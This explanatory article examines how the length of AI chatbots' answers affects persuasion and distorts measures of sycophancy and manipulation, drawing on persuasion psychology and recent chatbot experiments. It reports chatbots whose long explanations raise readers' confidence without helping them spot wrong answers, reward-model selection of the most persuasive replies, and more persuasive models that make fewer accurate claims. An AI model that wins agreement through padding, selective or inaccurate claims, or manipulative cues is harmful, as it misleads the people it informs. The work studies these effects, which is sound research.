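# Response length in AI persuasion: how longer answers change beliefs and distort measures of influence

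## What response length is and where it enters the measurement of influence

Response length is the amount of text in an AI chatbot's answer, or in a whole conversation with one. It matters to research on AI persuasion because chatbots write much more than people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had chatbots and elite competitive debaters argue British policy questions in typed conversations. The chatbots averaged 294 words per message and the debaters 54. The extra text may change what a reader believes. It may also change the score that a person or another AI model gives the answer for persuasiveness, flattery or manipulation, and researchers can mistake an effect on the score for an effect on the reader.

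A school physics question describes a moving 1.5 kg cart that hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it, then asks whether the two carts share the same velocity, kinetic energy, mass or momentum immediately afterwards. A chatbot could answer in 120 words, or in 30: "Velocity. The two carts stick together in the collision, so from that moment they move as one body, at one speed and in one direction, whatever each of them weighs." In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used this question and several hundred others, with short and long explanations of about these lengths, and asked readers how likely the chatbot's answer was to be correct.

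Suppose one group of readers puts that probability at 70% after the short explanation, and a similar group puts it at 80% after the long one. The meaning of this difference depends on what is in the extra 90 words. They might rule out the remaining options by explaining that, at a shared velocity, the heavier cart has three times the momentum and three times the kinetic energy of the lighter one. A reader who follows this further argument has a better reason to accept the answer. Or the extra words might only repeat the question and give the same reason three times. Readers who then grow more confident have probably taken the length itself as a sign of care or knowledge. The two percentages look the same in both cases. They also don't show whether the readers are any better off, since a long explanation of a wrong answer could raise confidence just as much. To find that out, an experimenter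 has to mix right and wrong answers and check whether readers get better at telling them apart.

### Observing readers and grading text

The field's terms overlap. In their review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) use "influence" for any change that someone or something causes in a person's beliefs or behaviour. They define persuasion as influence that works through the person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. It includes rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which deceives people or exploits their weaknesses. They admit that the line between the two is blurred, for instance when a persuader selects only the facts that help the case. Sycophancy is narrower and means telling users what they want to hear, through agreement, flattery or endorsement, at the expense of accuracy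 or good advice.

Researchers usually measure persuasion on people. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, say that the government should raise fuel duty, from 0 to 100. The experimenter assigns some of them at random to a chatbot with instructions to argue for the statement, and gives the rest, the control group, something else to do. Then everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the gap between the groups at the end, in percentage points:

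persuasive effect = mean final rating after the persuasive text − mean final rating in the control group

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the persuasive effect as the difference between the final ratings of the persuaded group and the control group. If both groups start at 50, the persuaded group ends at 61 and the control group ends at 52, the effect is 9 points, not 11, because 2 points of movement happened without any persuasion. Adjusting for each participant's first rating mainly makes the estimate more precise.

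The measured effect of a persuasive chatbot depends on what the control group did. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots shift users' views, control participants chatted with the bot about travel. An effect measured against an off-topic chat includes everything the persuasive text did, including any effect of its length. However, half of the study's topics concerned chatbots themselves, so talking to one about any subject might have shifted opinions. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) instead gave their control group one-sided information cards to read. Their results therefore measure what a conversation adds to a short piece of slanted reading, which excludes part of the effect of reading itself. They also report odds ratios for participants who strengthened or reversed their belief, so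 their results do not convert directly into percentage points.

Some studies ask people to rate how persuasive a text seems instead of measuring whether it changed their beliefs. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists this perceived effectiveness among the outcomes that researchers have counted as persuasion, along with attitude change, intentions and compliance. Jones and Bergen caution that perceived and actual effectiveness are only weakly related.

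Researchers usually measure sycophancy and manipulation by grading. A grader, either a person or a language model, scores or compares answers, generally with a rubric, which is a list of features to look for. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) offers a typical rubric. The grader reads a conversation between a user and a chatbot and marks eight statements about the chatbot from 1 to 5, including that it "showed excessive flattery" and that it questioned the user's assumptions, which is scored in reverse. The user does not take part in the scoring. People used the scale first, followed by three language models, which marked 838 conversations.

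Akbulut and colleagues use a model to check each reply for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. They call the share of replies containing at least one cue propensity. They separately measure changes in the same participants' beliefs and behaviour, and call this efficacy. Propensity is a proxy for the harm of being subjected to improper means of influence, and efficacy is a proxy for the harm of ending up with a changed belief or decision.

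So measured belief change and a transcript's manipulation score can disagree. A chatbot might use a crude scare tactic that raises its manipulation score but changes no participant's beliefs. Or it might change opinions substantially with true, relevant facts and score zero for manipulation. Length can affect either measure. It affects belief change only by influencing the participant, and the change is real whatever caused it. But a transcript's score can change because length influenced the grader, even if it had no effect on the participant. A longer reply also has more places where a manipulative cue could occur, so a score based on finding at least one cue can rise with length even if the grader makes no mistakes.

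### Words, tokens, claims and padding

Researchers measure response length in words or tokens, the units in which language models process text. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and 100 tokens of ordinary English is roughly 75 words.

It matters more whether a figure is per message or per conversation. A chatbot that writes 300 words per message produces 1,800 words over six exchanges, while one that writes 50 words per message produces 300 in total. The model largely determines the length of a message, but the length of a conversation also depends on the reader. Participants in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could stop after two exchanges or continue to ten. People who continue may well have been more interested or open to changing their minds already, so a link between long conversations and large belief changes is weak evidence that the extra text caused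 the changes.

Claim count is the number of fact-checkable statements in a conversation, whether true or false. It includes statements like "Fuel duty has not risen since 2011" but not ones like "fairness matters". Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model extract these statements from each message, and they call the total "information density" in the 2025 paper and "claim density" in the 2026 one. Both names are misleading because neither total is divided by length. Claims per 100 words measures how densely a text is packed with claims. A conversation of 1,800 words with 36 claims has 2 claims per 100 words, and one of 300 words with 12 claims has 4. The first has three times as many claims but is half as dense, so a finding that "denser" conversations persuade better could mean opposite things depending on the measure.

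Padding is extra text that adds no new claim, argument or evidence. Text without a checkable claim is not always padding, since an argument from principle or an analogy can give a reader something new to consider. Deciding what counts as padding takes judgement, because a sentence that is padding for a physicist may clarify the point for a beginner.

### Three causal roles

Length can relate to a score or a belief in three ways, shown here with arrows that mean "affects".

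- Length as a mediator: chatbot → length → reader's belief
- Length as a source of grader error: length → grader's score, with quality unchanged
- Length caught up in confounding: topic → length, and topic → belief or score

Length is a mediator, a step on the causal path, when one chatbot persuades readers more than another partly because its answers are longer. Readers may take length as a sign of quality or expertise instead of weighing the content, or they may be persuaded by the additional claims in a longer text. The total effect of switching chatbots includes every causal path, while the direct effect is what remains when the experimenter holds length fixed. If a chatbot moves readers by 10 points more than its rival when both write freely, and by 6 points more when both write 100 words, then in the simplest case 4 of the 10 points came from the difference in length.

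Grader error involves no reader. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) gives a small example in which GPT-4, acting as grader, picked a redundant answer to a simple question. Length bias is a grader's tendency to score answers of equal quality differently because of their length. Equal quality is hard to establish because longer answers are often better, and a grader who prefers them for that reason has made no error.

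Confounding arises when a third factor affects both length and the outcome. Suppose half of a set of conversations concern an obscure planning rule and half concern abortion. The planning rule takes longer to explain, and few readers hold a firm view on it, so longer messages coincide with larger belief changes. The confounder is the topic, and halving the messages might not make the belief changes any smaller. Question difficulty can also confound a grader's scores. If hard questions draw both longer and worse answers, length looks harmful.

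Length can also confound studies of other factors. If long answers contain more flattery and graders rate long answers higher regardless of flattery, then in a comparison of flattering and unflattering answers, the measured effect of flattery will include some of the effect of length.

Papers do not always distinguish these roles. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects a popular benchmark in which a model grader compares chatbots' answers. Its summary lists the grader's preference for longer outputs among "known confounders", but its causal diagram treats length as an undesirable mediator. Adjusting for a confounder brings an estimate closer to the true effect, while adjusting for a mediator removes part of the real effect. Length control, meaning any design or statistical adjustment that compares answers as if they were equally long, can therefore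 correct the estimate in one study and distort it in another.

### Graders inside the training process

Graders also help to decide how long chatbots' answers are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people would probably prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Some developers replace the human judges with an AI. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several drafts and to evaluate finished systems, but Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that it is often unclear what these models reward. Comparing the average reward of helpful and unhelpful answers doesn't settle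 the question, because if the helpful answers in the sample are also longer, the comparison mixes the effect of helpfulness with the effect of length.

Jones and Bergen worry that human judges who mean to reward helpfulness may instead reward whatever seems helpful. A long answer can seem helpful partly because it looks complete. If the reward model learns this preference for long answers, the chatbot learns to write them, and a grader with the same preference may later give those answers higher scores.

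### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about how length affects readers. One view is that length itself persuades, because readers take a long answer for a thorough one. Another is that longer answers persuade because they contain more claims, so padding would achieve nothing. A third is that extra length adds little once the main points are made, or puts readers off. Even researchers who favour the second view have not settled how additional claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) list three possibilities that their data cannot separate: each claim may add a little, more claims may raise the chance of including an argument that suits a particular reader, or the number of claims may itself suggest that the case is strong. The last possibility is close to the view that length itself persuades. It also matters to whether the influence is acceptable, since Akbulut and colleagues count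 exploiting mental shortcuts as a form of manipulation.

The other dispute is whether influence scores should exclude the effect of length. Dubois and colleagues ask which answer a grader would have preferred if both had been equally long. That makes sense for measuring general quality, because a chatbot should not win by writing more. This adjustment is harder to justify for influence. It corrects an error if the extra words sway only the grader, but if they sway the reader, the adjusted score describes a shorter conversation that never took place and may understate the chatbot's influence.

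## The view that length persuades by itself, as a sign of thoroughness

If length persuades by itself, someone who reads three arguments padded from 240 words to 480 should end up closer to the writer's position, even though the padding adds no reasons. This response can be reasonable, because people learn from experience that writers with a strong case tend to have more to say. Readers can also see a text's length at a glance, while judging its arguments takes effort and often knowledge they don't have.

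Suppose half of the answers a reader has seen were well supported, and 60% of those were long, compared with 30% of the poorly supported ones. Out of 100 answers, 30 would be long and well supported, and 15 would be long and poorly supported. A long answer would then have a two-in-three chance of being well supported, so the reader would be right to trust it more. A chatbot can break this connection because it can produce extra words with almost no effort. If it writes long answers regardless of their quality, and half are still well supported, a long answer has only a one-in-two chance of being well supported, but a reader relying on past experience will still put the chance at two in three.

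### Two theories of quick and careful judgement

The psychology behind this view comes mainly from two theories that social psychologists developed around 1980. Both are called dual-process theories because they distinguish weighing arguments carefully from quicker ways of reaching an opinion.

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes to persuasion, which differ in how much people "elaborate" on a message, meaning how carefully they think about its arguments and relate them to what they already know. Elaboration depends on motivation, such as whether the issue affects them, and on ability, such as how much they know and whether they are distracted. People with enough of both take the central route, in which they examine the arguments and form an opinion from the thoughts these provoke. People who lack either take the peripheral route,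 in which they form an opinion without examining the arguments, by relying on a cue from the situation. The model's examples of cues include attractive speakers, expert speakers and the number of arguments.

The peripheral route can still involve thinking. Petty and Cacioppo compare it to a student who hasn't studied for a multiple-choice exam and reasons about the exam instead of the subject, picking "b" because the last two answers were "c".

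They also hold that the same feature of a message can affect different readers in different ways. Extra arguments might impress someone who is skimming and give a close reader more to think about, so we can't tell how a longer message persuaded people just from the fact that it did.

Shelly Chaiken developed the heuristic-systematic model, later working with Alice Eagly. Systematic processing is much like the central route, while heuristic processing means applying a simple learned rule, such as "experts are usually right". The two can happen together, and in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, a review of both theories, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) describe three ways they might combine: careful reading might override the rule, their effects might add up, or the rule might bias the reading. If the rule biases the reading, someone who takes a long answer for an expert's would judge its arguments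 more generously, so length could influence even people who read every word.

*Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) applied the model to length. People who have found that strong messages tend to contain longer and more detailed arguments may learn a rule that "length implies strength". Readers who follow this rule use length as a sign of quality, or "length cue", without weighing the content.

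Both theories suggest that this cue should matter most to readers who don't care about the issue or can't judge the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo add that opinions formed from cues fade sooner, predict behaviour less well and are easier to change with opposing arguments. If they are right, a chatbot that persuades only by writing a lot should change readers' opinions straight after the conversation, but most of that change should be gone some weeks later.

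### Three arguments or nine

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) was the model for the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers gave undergraduates a message that went against their views, with strong or weak arguments and an expert or inexpert source. The strength of the arguments mattered more when the issue affected the students personally, and the source's expertise mattered more when it didn't.

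In their 1984 paper *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, Petty and Cacioppo varied the number of arguments instead of the expertise of the source. Students in the main experiment received a message proposing that university students pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. It contained either three or nine arguments, all of them strong or all of them weak. One strong argument was that the exam would earn the university the highest rating from a national accrediting board. One weak argument likened requiring the exam of graduate students but not undergraduates to racial discrimination. Some students had reason to think the exam would affect them, and others did not. Crossing the three factors gave eight groups.

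The number of arguments had more influence on the uninvolved students, who agreed more with nine arguments than with three even when the arguments were weak. The quality of the arguments had more influence on the involved students, and when they were given extra arguments, only good ones helped persuade them. In an earlier pilot study, uninvolved students found three strong arguments more persuasive when three weak ones were added, but involved students did not.

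This is good evidence that people with little at stake can respond to the number of arguments without much regard to their quality. But the experiment didn't test padding, because nine arguments make more claims than three as well as taking up more space. Each weak argument may have moved the uninvolved students slightly, or they may have counted the arguments, and repeating three arguments at three times the length would not have raised the count.

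The meaning of "strong" and "weak" is also disputed. Petty and Cacioppo called an argument strong if people who considered it carefully had mostly favourable thoughts in response, and weak if those thoughts were mostly unfavourable. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), a conference paper on these materials, discusses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's complaint that this is circular. If an argument counts as strong because attentive people respond well to it, finding that strong arguments persuade attentive people tells us little. The complaint weakens the finding about quality but not the finding about number, because the arguments can be counted without measuring how people respond to them.

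A more serious difficulty is that other experiments have not shown the same pattern. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read either two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable person. She told the involved students that they would discuss the topic at a later session. Six arguments changed their opinions more than two did, while the uninvolved students responded to the person's likability and not to the number of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo later found the reverse for uninvolved students. Chaiken's uninvolved students may have found likability an easier cue to use, in which case length is one of several cues and people can rely on another instead. That explanation fits both results, but it was proposed after they were known.

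*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a 1987 study, again compared three arguments with nine. The researchers raised involvement by letting some students vote on the questions in their own final exam. Neither involvement nor the number of arguments had a significant effect, alone or in combination. The arguments were of moderate quality, and the researchers suspected that mentioning the exam had made every group read diligently. If so, nobody was reading carelessly, which is when length is supposed to persuade. But if a passing mention of an exam can remove the effect, it may not be very robust outside the laboratory.

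### The same arguments in more words

Wood and colleagues came much closer to testing padding. They first gave 120 psychology students two minutes to list what they believed about preserving the environment, and another two minutes to list relevant things they had done. They counted the items to measure how much each student could bring to mind on the subject, then divided the students into 39 with little knowledge, 41 with a moderate amount and 40 with a lot.

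One or two weeks later, each student read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against preservation. He always gave three arguments, which were either strong or weak and either long or short. The long arguments averaged about 160 words, and the short ones 83 words if strong and 71 if weak. The long and short versions presented essentially the same information, and other students had rated them as similar in strength and ease of understanding. After reading the interview, the students rated their opinion of preservation from 1 (very favourable) to 15 (very unfavourable). Their opinions had averaged 2.2 at the start, so higher final scores mean more persuasion. The averages below are adjusted for each student's starting opinion.

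| Knowledge of the subject | Strong arguments, long | Strong arguments, short | Weak arguments, long | Weak arguments, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 4.9 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Moderate | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| A lot | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The longer text added about 1.5 points on average among students with little knowledge, a statistically significant difference, and about 0.1 among those with a lot. The knowledgeable students responded to the quality of the arguments instead, while the least knowledgeable were, if anything, slightly more persuaded by weak arguments.

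This is what the length cue should produce, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The overall test of whether length affects uninformed readers more than informed ones was not significant (p < .17). A narrower test, for a steady decline in the effect as knowledge rose, was only marginal (p < .10). Each of the twelve averages comes from 8 to 14 students, so a few unusual people could have moved any of them noticeably.

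The ratings also leave the mechanism uncertain. Overall, the students rated the speaker as more expert when he gave the long arguments, as one would expect if length suggests knowledge. But the students with little knowledge, whose opinions changed, rated him almost identically at either length (10.7 both times for strong arguments, and 8.3 and 8.4 for weak ones). The rise came mostly from the most knowledgeable students, who were not persuaded. The groups were small enough that this contrast could be chance, but the experiment doesn't show that uninformed readers changed their minds because a long answer made its author look expert. Length also didn't significantly affect how valid the students found the message. The less knowledgeable students may have applied the rule without being aware of it, or something else in the longer text may have persuaded them.

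The longer versions may have persuaded people through their detail rather than their length. Wood and colleagues describe them as both wordier and more detailed, and a detail can make an argument easier to picture or believe even if it adds no new point. Wood and colleagues also didn't control how much the students knew. In a pretest, students who could recall more about the environment also cared more about it, so the least knowledgeable group was probably also the least interested. Recall on an unrelated subject, psychological research, didn't predict who changed their mind about preservation, so a general trait such as diligence is an unlikely explanation. Knowledge of the environment and interest in it both remain possible explanations, since under dual-process theories a lack of either makes people rely on cues.

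### Longer explanations from a chatbot

The experiments of the 1980s used a few printed messages and small groups of students. Steyvers and colleagues used a far wider range of material in their study of chatbot explanations, including the question about the two carts. They ran three versions of the experiment with a total of 179 people, who each judged 40 answers. In two versions, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and in the third, GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Newer models have since replaced all three.

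The researchers asked each model for explanations at three levels of confidence and three lengths. Each explanation opened by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. The researchers gave no instruction about length for the long explanations and asked for as few words as possible for the short ones. The shortest explanations stated only the model's answer and how sure it was.

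| Model | Long explanation, median words | Short explanation, median words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 |
| PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 24 |

The bare statements had a median of 9 words. Participants never saw the same question twice, but the researchers rotated the nine styles so that different people judged each question in different styles, so long explanations couldn't look better just because they appeared with easier questions.

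People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. The Bayes factor was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against bare statements. The stated level of confidence also had a strong effect, with Bayes factors over 100 in every version of the experiment.

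The researchers then checked whether the greater confidence was deserved by measuring how well participants told right answers from wrong ones. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong answer, among those the participant judged. Someone who can always tell them apart scores 1, and someone who is guessing scores 0.5. AUC is separate from average confidence, because a reader who raised every estimate by ten points would become more confident without getting any better at telling right from wrong.

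Participants scored an average of 0.54 at spotting mistakes with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement. The Bayes factor for the difference was 0.23, so the data were about four times more probable if the two were equally informative than if they differed. About 100 extra words had made readers more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers, which participants didn't see, were more informative, scoring between 0.75 and 0.78. When the researchers analysed only cases where the stated confidence matched that internal probability, participants' scores improved, so an accurate statement of uncertainty helped them more than a longer explanation did.

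Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations at a shallow level and relied on simple cues such as length. Like the students with little knowledge in the 1985 experiment, the participants were poorly placed to judge the explanations on their content. On the multiple-choice questions, they went along with the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time.

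But a careful reader could have found the long explanations more convincing on their merits, since they usually contained more reasons. In GPT-3.5's explanations expressing certainty that the two joined carts would share a velocity, the short version gave one bad reason, that velocity is conserved in collisions. The long version described the carts sticking together and then ruled out other options because the carts had different masses.

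Reading the reasons attentively would help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if good reasons appeared mainly with right answers. The models chose an answer first and explained it afterwards, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model tends to generate text supporting the answer it has chosen. A wrong answer could then come with as many plausible reasons as a right one. People who read each reason attentively, but lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong with it, would grow more confident in right and wrong answers equally, which is what happened.

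So the experiment shows that extra length failed to inform readers. It doesn't show that they responded to the length itself, because they may have responded to the additional reasons, as the rival explanation based on claim counts holds. The comparison with bare statements is even less useful here, because bare statements give no reasons at all. To isolate the effect of padding, an experimenter would have to lengthen the short explanations without adding a reason.

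Steyvers and colleagues cite more direct evidence from another field. Goldberg and colleagues reported in 2023 that people rated longer peer reviews of scientific papers as more informative and persuasive, even when they contained the same information. This supports the view that readers use length as a sign of quality. However, the study measured how persuasive the reviews seemed, not whether they changed readers' beliefs.

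### Whether a length cue differs from an argument

Kruglanski and Thompson reject the division between two routes to persuasion that this account of length relies on. In their single-route theory, the unimodel, people always form opinions by drawing conclusions from evidence. In their example, Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, argues that freon in household appliances should be banned because it destroys the ozone layer. One reader accepts the ban because they believe that anything that damages the ozone layer should be banned, and they learn that freon does. Another accepts it because they believe that experts' opinions are correct, and they learn that Dr Smith is an expert. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that both readers reasoned in the same way, by combining a general belief with a particular fact, whereas dual-process theorists would say that they took different routes.

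The length cue follows the same pattern as an ordinary argument. A reader believes that long answers are usually sound because they offer more support, sees that this answer is long, and concludes that it is probably sound. The reader's premise may be false, but premises in ordinary arguments can be false too.

Kruglanski and Thompson argue that so many experiments seemed to show two routes because some evidence is harder to process. Long, complex or unclear information takes effort to turn into a usable reason, so people with little motivation or ability will register only what is simple. If an experiment conveys a speaker's expertise in one line and the arguments in several paragraphs, uninterested readers will respond to the expertise. That result may be due to the difference in length, rather than to expertise and arguments being different kinds of thing. Kruglanski and Thompson compare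 expertise and arguments to caplets and tablets of the same painkiller. A particular caplet might contain a larger dose than a particular tablet, but at equal doses the form makes no difference.

In *Informational Length and Order of Presentation as Determinants of Persuasion* (2005), Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues found that earlier experimenters had typically presented cues briefly and early, and arguments later and at greater length. In their own experiments, they varied the length and position of the arguments. Brief, early arguments had more influence on people with little motivation, as cues are supposed to, while long, late arguments had more influence on people with more motivation.

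Dual-process theorists can reply that Petty and Cacioppo define the peripheral route by what the reader is thinking about, not by how brief or easy the thinking is. They count even complex reasoning as peripheral if it isn't about the merits of the issue. By that definition, a reader who infers from an answer's length that it is sound is on the peripheral route, even if the inference is sensible. Kruglanski and Thompson could answer that this describes the content of the reader's evidence, not a separate psychological process. The disagreement then depends on whether cues and arguments still have different effects when they are equally easy to process.

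On either account, length can influence readers in two opposite ways. Someone in a hurry takes in a smaller share of a longer answer's reasons but notices its length at once. Adding words can therefore weaken the content's influence on that reader and strengthen the influence of length. An experimenter who measures only the final belief won't know how far these effects have cancelled out.

The accounts differ on what mistake the reader makes. If length bypasses reasoning, a chatbot that gains trust by writing more is exploiting a mental shortcut. If length is a piece of evidence, the reader is wrongly assuming that it still means what it used to, and correcting that assumption should help. Researchers could test this by telling half the readers that the chatbot writes at the same length whether or not its answer is sound. If those readers had been treating length as evidence of quality, long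 answers should impress them less. If the additional reasons had persuaded them, the warning should make little difference.

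## The view that length persuades by carrying more claims

A longer answer may also persuade because it tells the reader more. On this view, readers respond to the relevant evidence in an answer, and length has no effect of its own. A short answer should then persuade as well as a long one that makes the same claims.

The idea is much older than chatbots. *The Relation of Cognitive and Memorial Processes to Persuasion in a Simulated Jury Trial* (Calder, Insko and Yandell, 1974) varied how many arguments people read for each side of a court case, and found that judgements moved towards the side with more arguments. The usual explanation is that each additional argument gives people more to think about, and if the argument is good, most of their thoughts about it will be favourable.

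It can be rational to be persuaded more by an answer that makes more claims. Suppose a reader thinks a congestion charge has a 50% chance of reducing traffic, then learns that traffic fell in a city that introduced one. If a fall is twice as likely when charges work as when they don't, the odds that they work rise from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67%. The same result in a second, independent city raises the odds to 4:1 (80%), and in a third to 8:1 (89%). Repeating the first city's result at greater length doesn't change the odds.

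Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, takes this as good news for human rationality. He argues that chatbots have no special power over people's minds and persuade the same way anyone does, by citing evidence and making arguments. He bases this partly on the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which provide the most evidence for the view.

### Eight prompts and 707 issues

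Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models. There were 42,357 different participants, or 76,977 if people are counted once for each experiment they took part in. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract every checkable claim from about 91,000 persuasive conversations. This produced 466,769 claims, or about five per conversation. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with the average count of two professional fact-checkers.

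The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt told it to lead with evidence and research findings, and to "focus on NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of". Other prompts called for techniques from political psychology, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, or showing that other people agree ("norms"). In deep canvassing, the chatbot drew out the user's views before arguing. A mixed prompt described several of these strategies and let the chatbot choose.

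Across all the experiments, the information prompt persuaded best. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for the basic prompt, and the researchers' pooled estimate of the difference was 2.29 points. The third experiment, which used the most capable models, had these averages:

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Final agreement (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | 74.5 |
| Mixed | 12.4 | 73.6 |
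| Debate | 12.8 | 72.8 |
| Basic | 4.3 | 71.7 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | 70.9 |
| Norms | 12.0 | 70.8 |
| Moral values | 2.1 | 69.9 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | 68.2 |

Prompts that produced more claims generally produced more agreement. When Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a line through the averages for every prompt in every experiment, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, its interval was 0.09 to 0.99.

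They also estimated how much of the variation between experimental conditions, including different models and training methods, the number of claims could explain. They predicted the average number of claims in each condition, then measured how much adding this number improved a prediction of people's final opinions based on their initial opinions and the experiment they took part in. As a ceiling, they used a model that also included a direct prediction of opinion change from everything they had varied. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the additional variation that this ceiling could explain, and for 75% among models that AI companies had themselves trained for conversation. These percentages are shares of the variation between conditions, not of the much greater variation between individual readers.

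A third piece of evidence comes from a reward model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change the user's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. With open models that the researchers had trained for conversation, this method raised persuasion by 2.32 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation, although they had not trained the reward model to detect claims. With the companies' own models in the third experiment, it raised persuasion by only 0.80 points and added only 0.32 claims.

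This fits the view, but the extra claims are too few to explain the whole gain. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 extra claims should add about 0.35 points, less than a sixth of the gain. The reward model must also have picked replies that were better in some other way, perhaps with more relevant claims or better answers to the user's objections.

The slope of 0.30 has a similar problem. The researchers assigned prompts at random, not claims, so the slope measures the effect of a claim only if the prompts changed opinions solely through the number of claims. The information prompt also asked for analogies, expert opinions, answers to common misconceptions and an authoritative presentation. Any of these might persuade people, and if they did, the slope would overstate the effect of the claims.

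### A count that grows with length

The researchers conclude that chatbots persuade best when they pack their dialogue with information. But their "information density" is a count of claims, which grows with length as well as with density:

claims per conversation = claims per 100 words × (words in the conversation ÷ 100)

A chatbot that goes from 5 claims to 20 may have written four times as much text at the same density, fitted four times as many claims into the same length, or done some of both. In the first case, a reader who responded only to length would be persuaded more, just as the claims view predicts. The conversation prompts set no word limit, so a chatbot with more facts to present could write more.

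Comparing conversations with equal numbers of words would help separate the explanations, but the published article and its supplement contain no analysis by word count. They give the number of messages per conversation, but a message can be one line or several paragraphs. The conversation logs are not public, for privacy reasons, so other researchers can't count the words.

The message counts rule out one simple version of the length view, that more messages mean more persuasion. In the third experiment, the GPT models sent about 7.7 messages per conversation when deep canvassing and about 6.5 with the information prompt. Deep canvassing had the most messages per conversation but persuaded least. However, its messages were mostly meant to ask questions and reflect answers back, so they may well have been short, and the information prompt could still have produced more text overall.

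Length also complicates the finding that conversation persuades better than a single message. Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to the model. The messages moved opinions by 6.1 and 6.9 points, and conversations with the same models moved them about 3 points more. Conversation may work better because the chatbot can respond to the user's doubts. But a chatbot will usually write more than 200 words over several messages and can make more claims, which could partly explain the difference.

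Hackenburg and colleagues also checked their results against a measure that didn't involve counting claims. After the conversation, participants rated their agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot" from 0 to 100. Prompts with higher ratings were also more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.90. This addresses the concern that the claim counter was responding to writing style. It doesn't show that participants learned anything, since a long answer can feel informative even when it isn't. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. Hackenburg's participants also rated their learning after giving their final opinion, so those who had changed their minds may have concluded that they must have learned something.

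Researchers have since limited how many words a chatbot could use, told it to be concise, or stopped it from using facts. Such experiments come closer to separating the effect of length from the effect of claims than any reanalysis of these counts.

### Claims that did not persuade

Even without word counts, the table above shows that the number of claims can be a poor guide to persuasion. The norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded slightly less. The mixed prompt produced almost the same number of claims as the norms prompt, but its readers' final agreement was 2.8 points higher. Norms conversations relied on facts about what other people think, such as levels of local support. A reader who wants to know whether a policy would work may reasonably find these facts irrelevant.

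This result counts against the idea that readers are impressed by the number of facts alone. If they were, 12 facts about public opinion should work about as well as 12 facts of other kinds. It also counts against treating each claim as having a fixed effect of 0.30 points. The claims view is more plausible if it is about relevant evidence, which nobody has counted.

Comparing models gives a similar picture. These are the results for the information prompt in the third experiment:

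| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | "Learned a lot" (0–100) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10.9 | 84% | 72.5 | 10.4 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 72% | 78.6 | 15.5 points |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 27.8 | 62% | 80.3 | 15.4 points |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 45% | 74.8 | 11.8 points |

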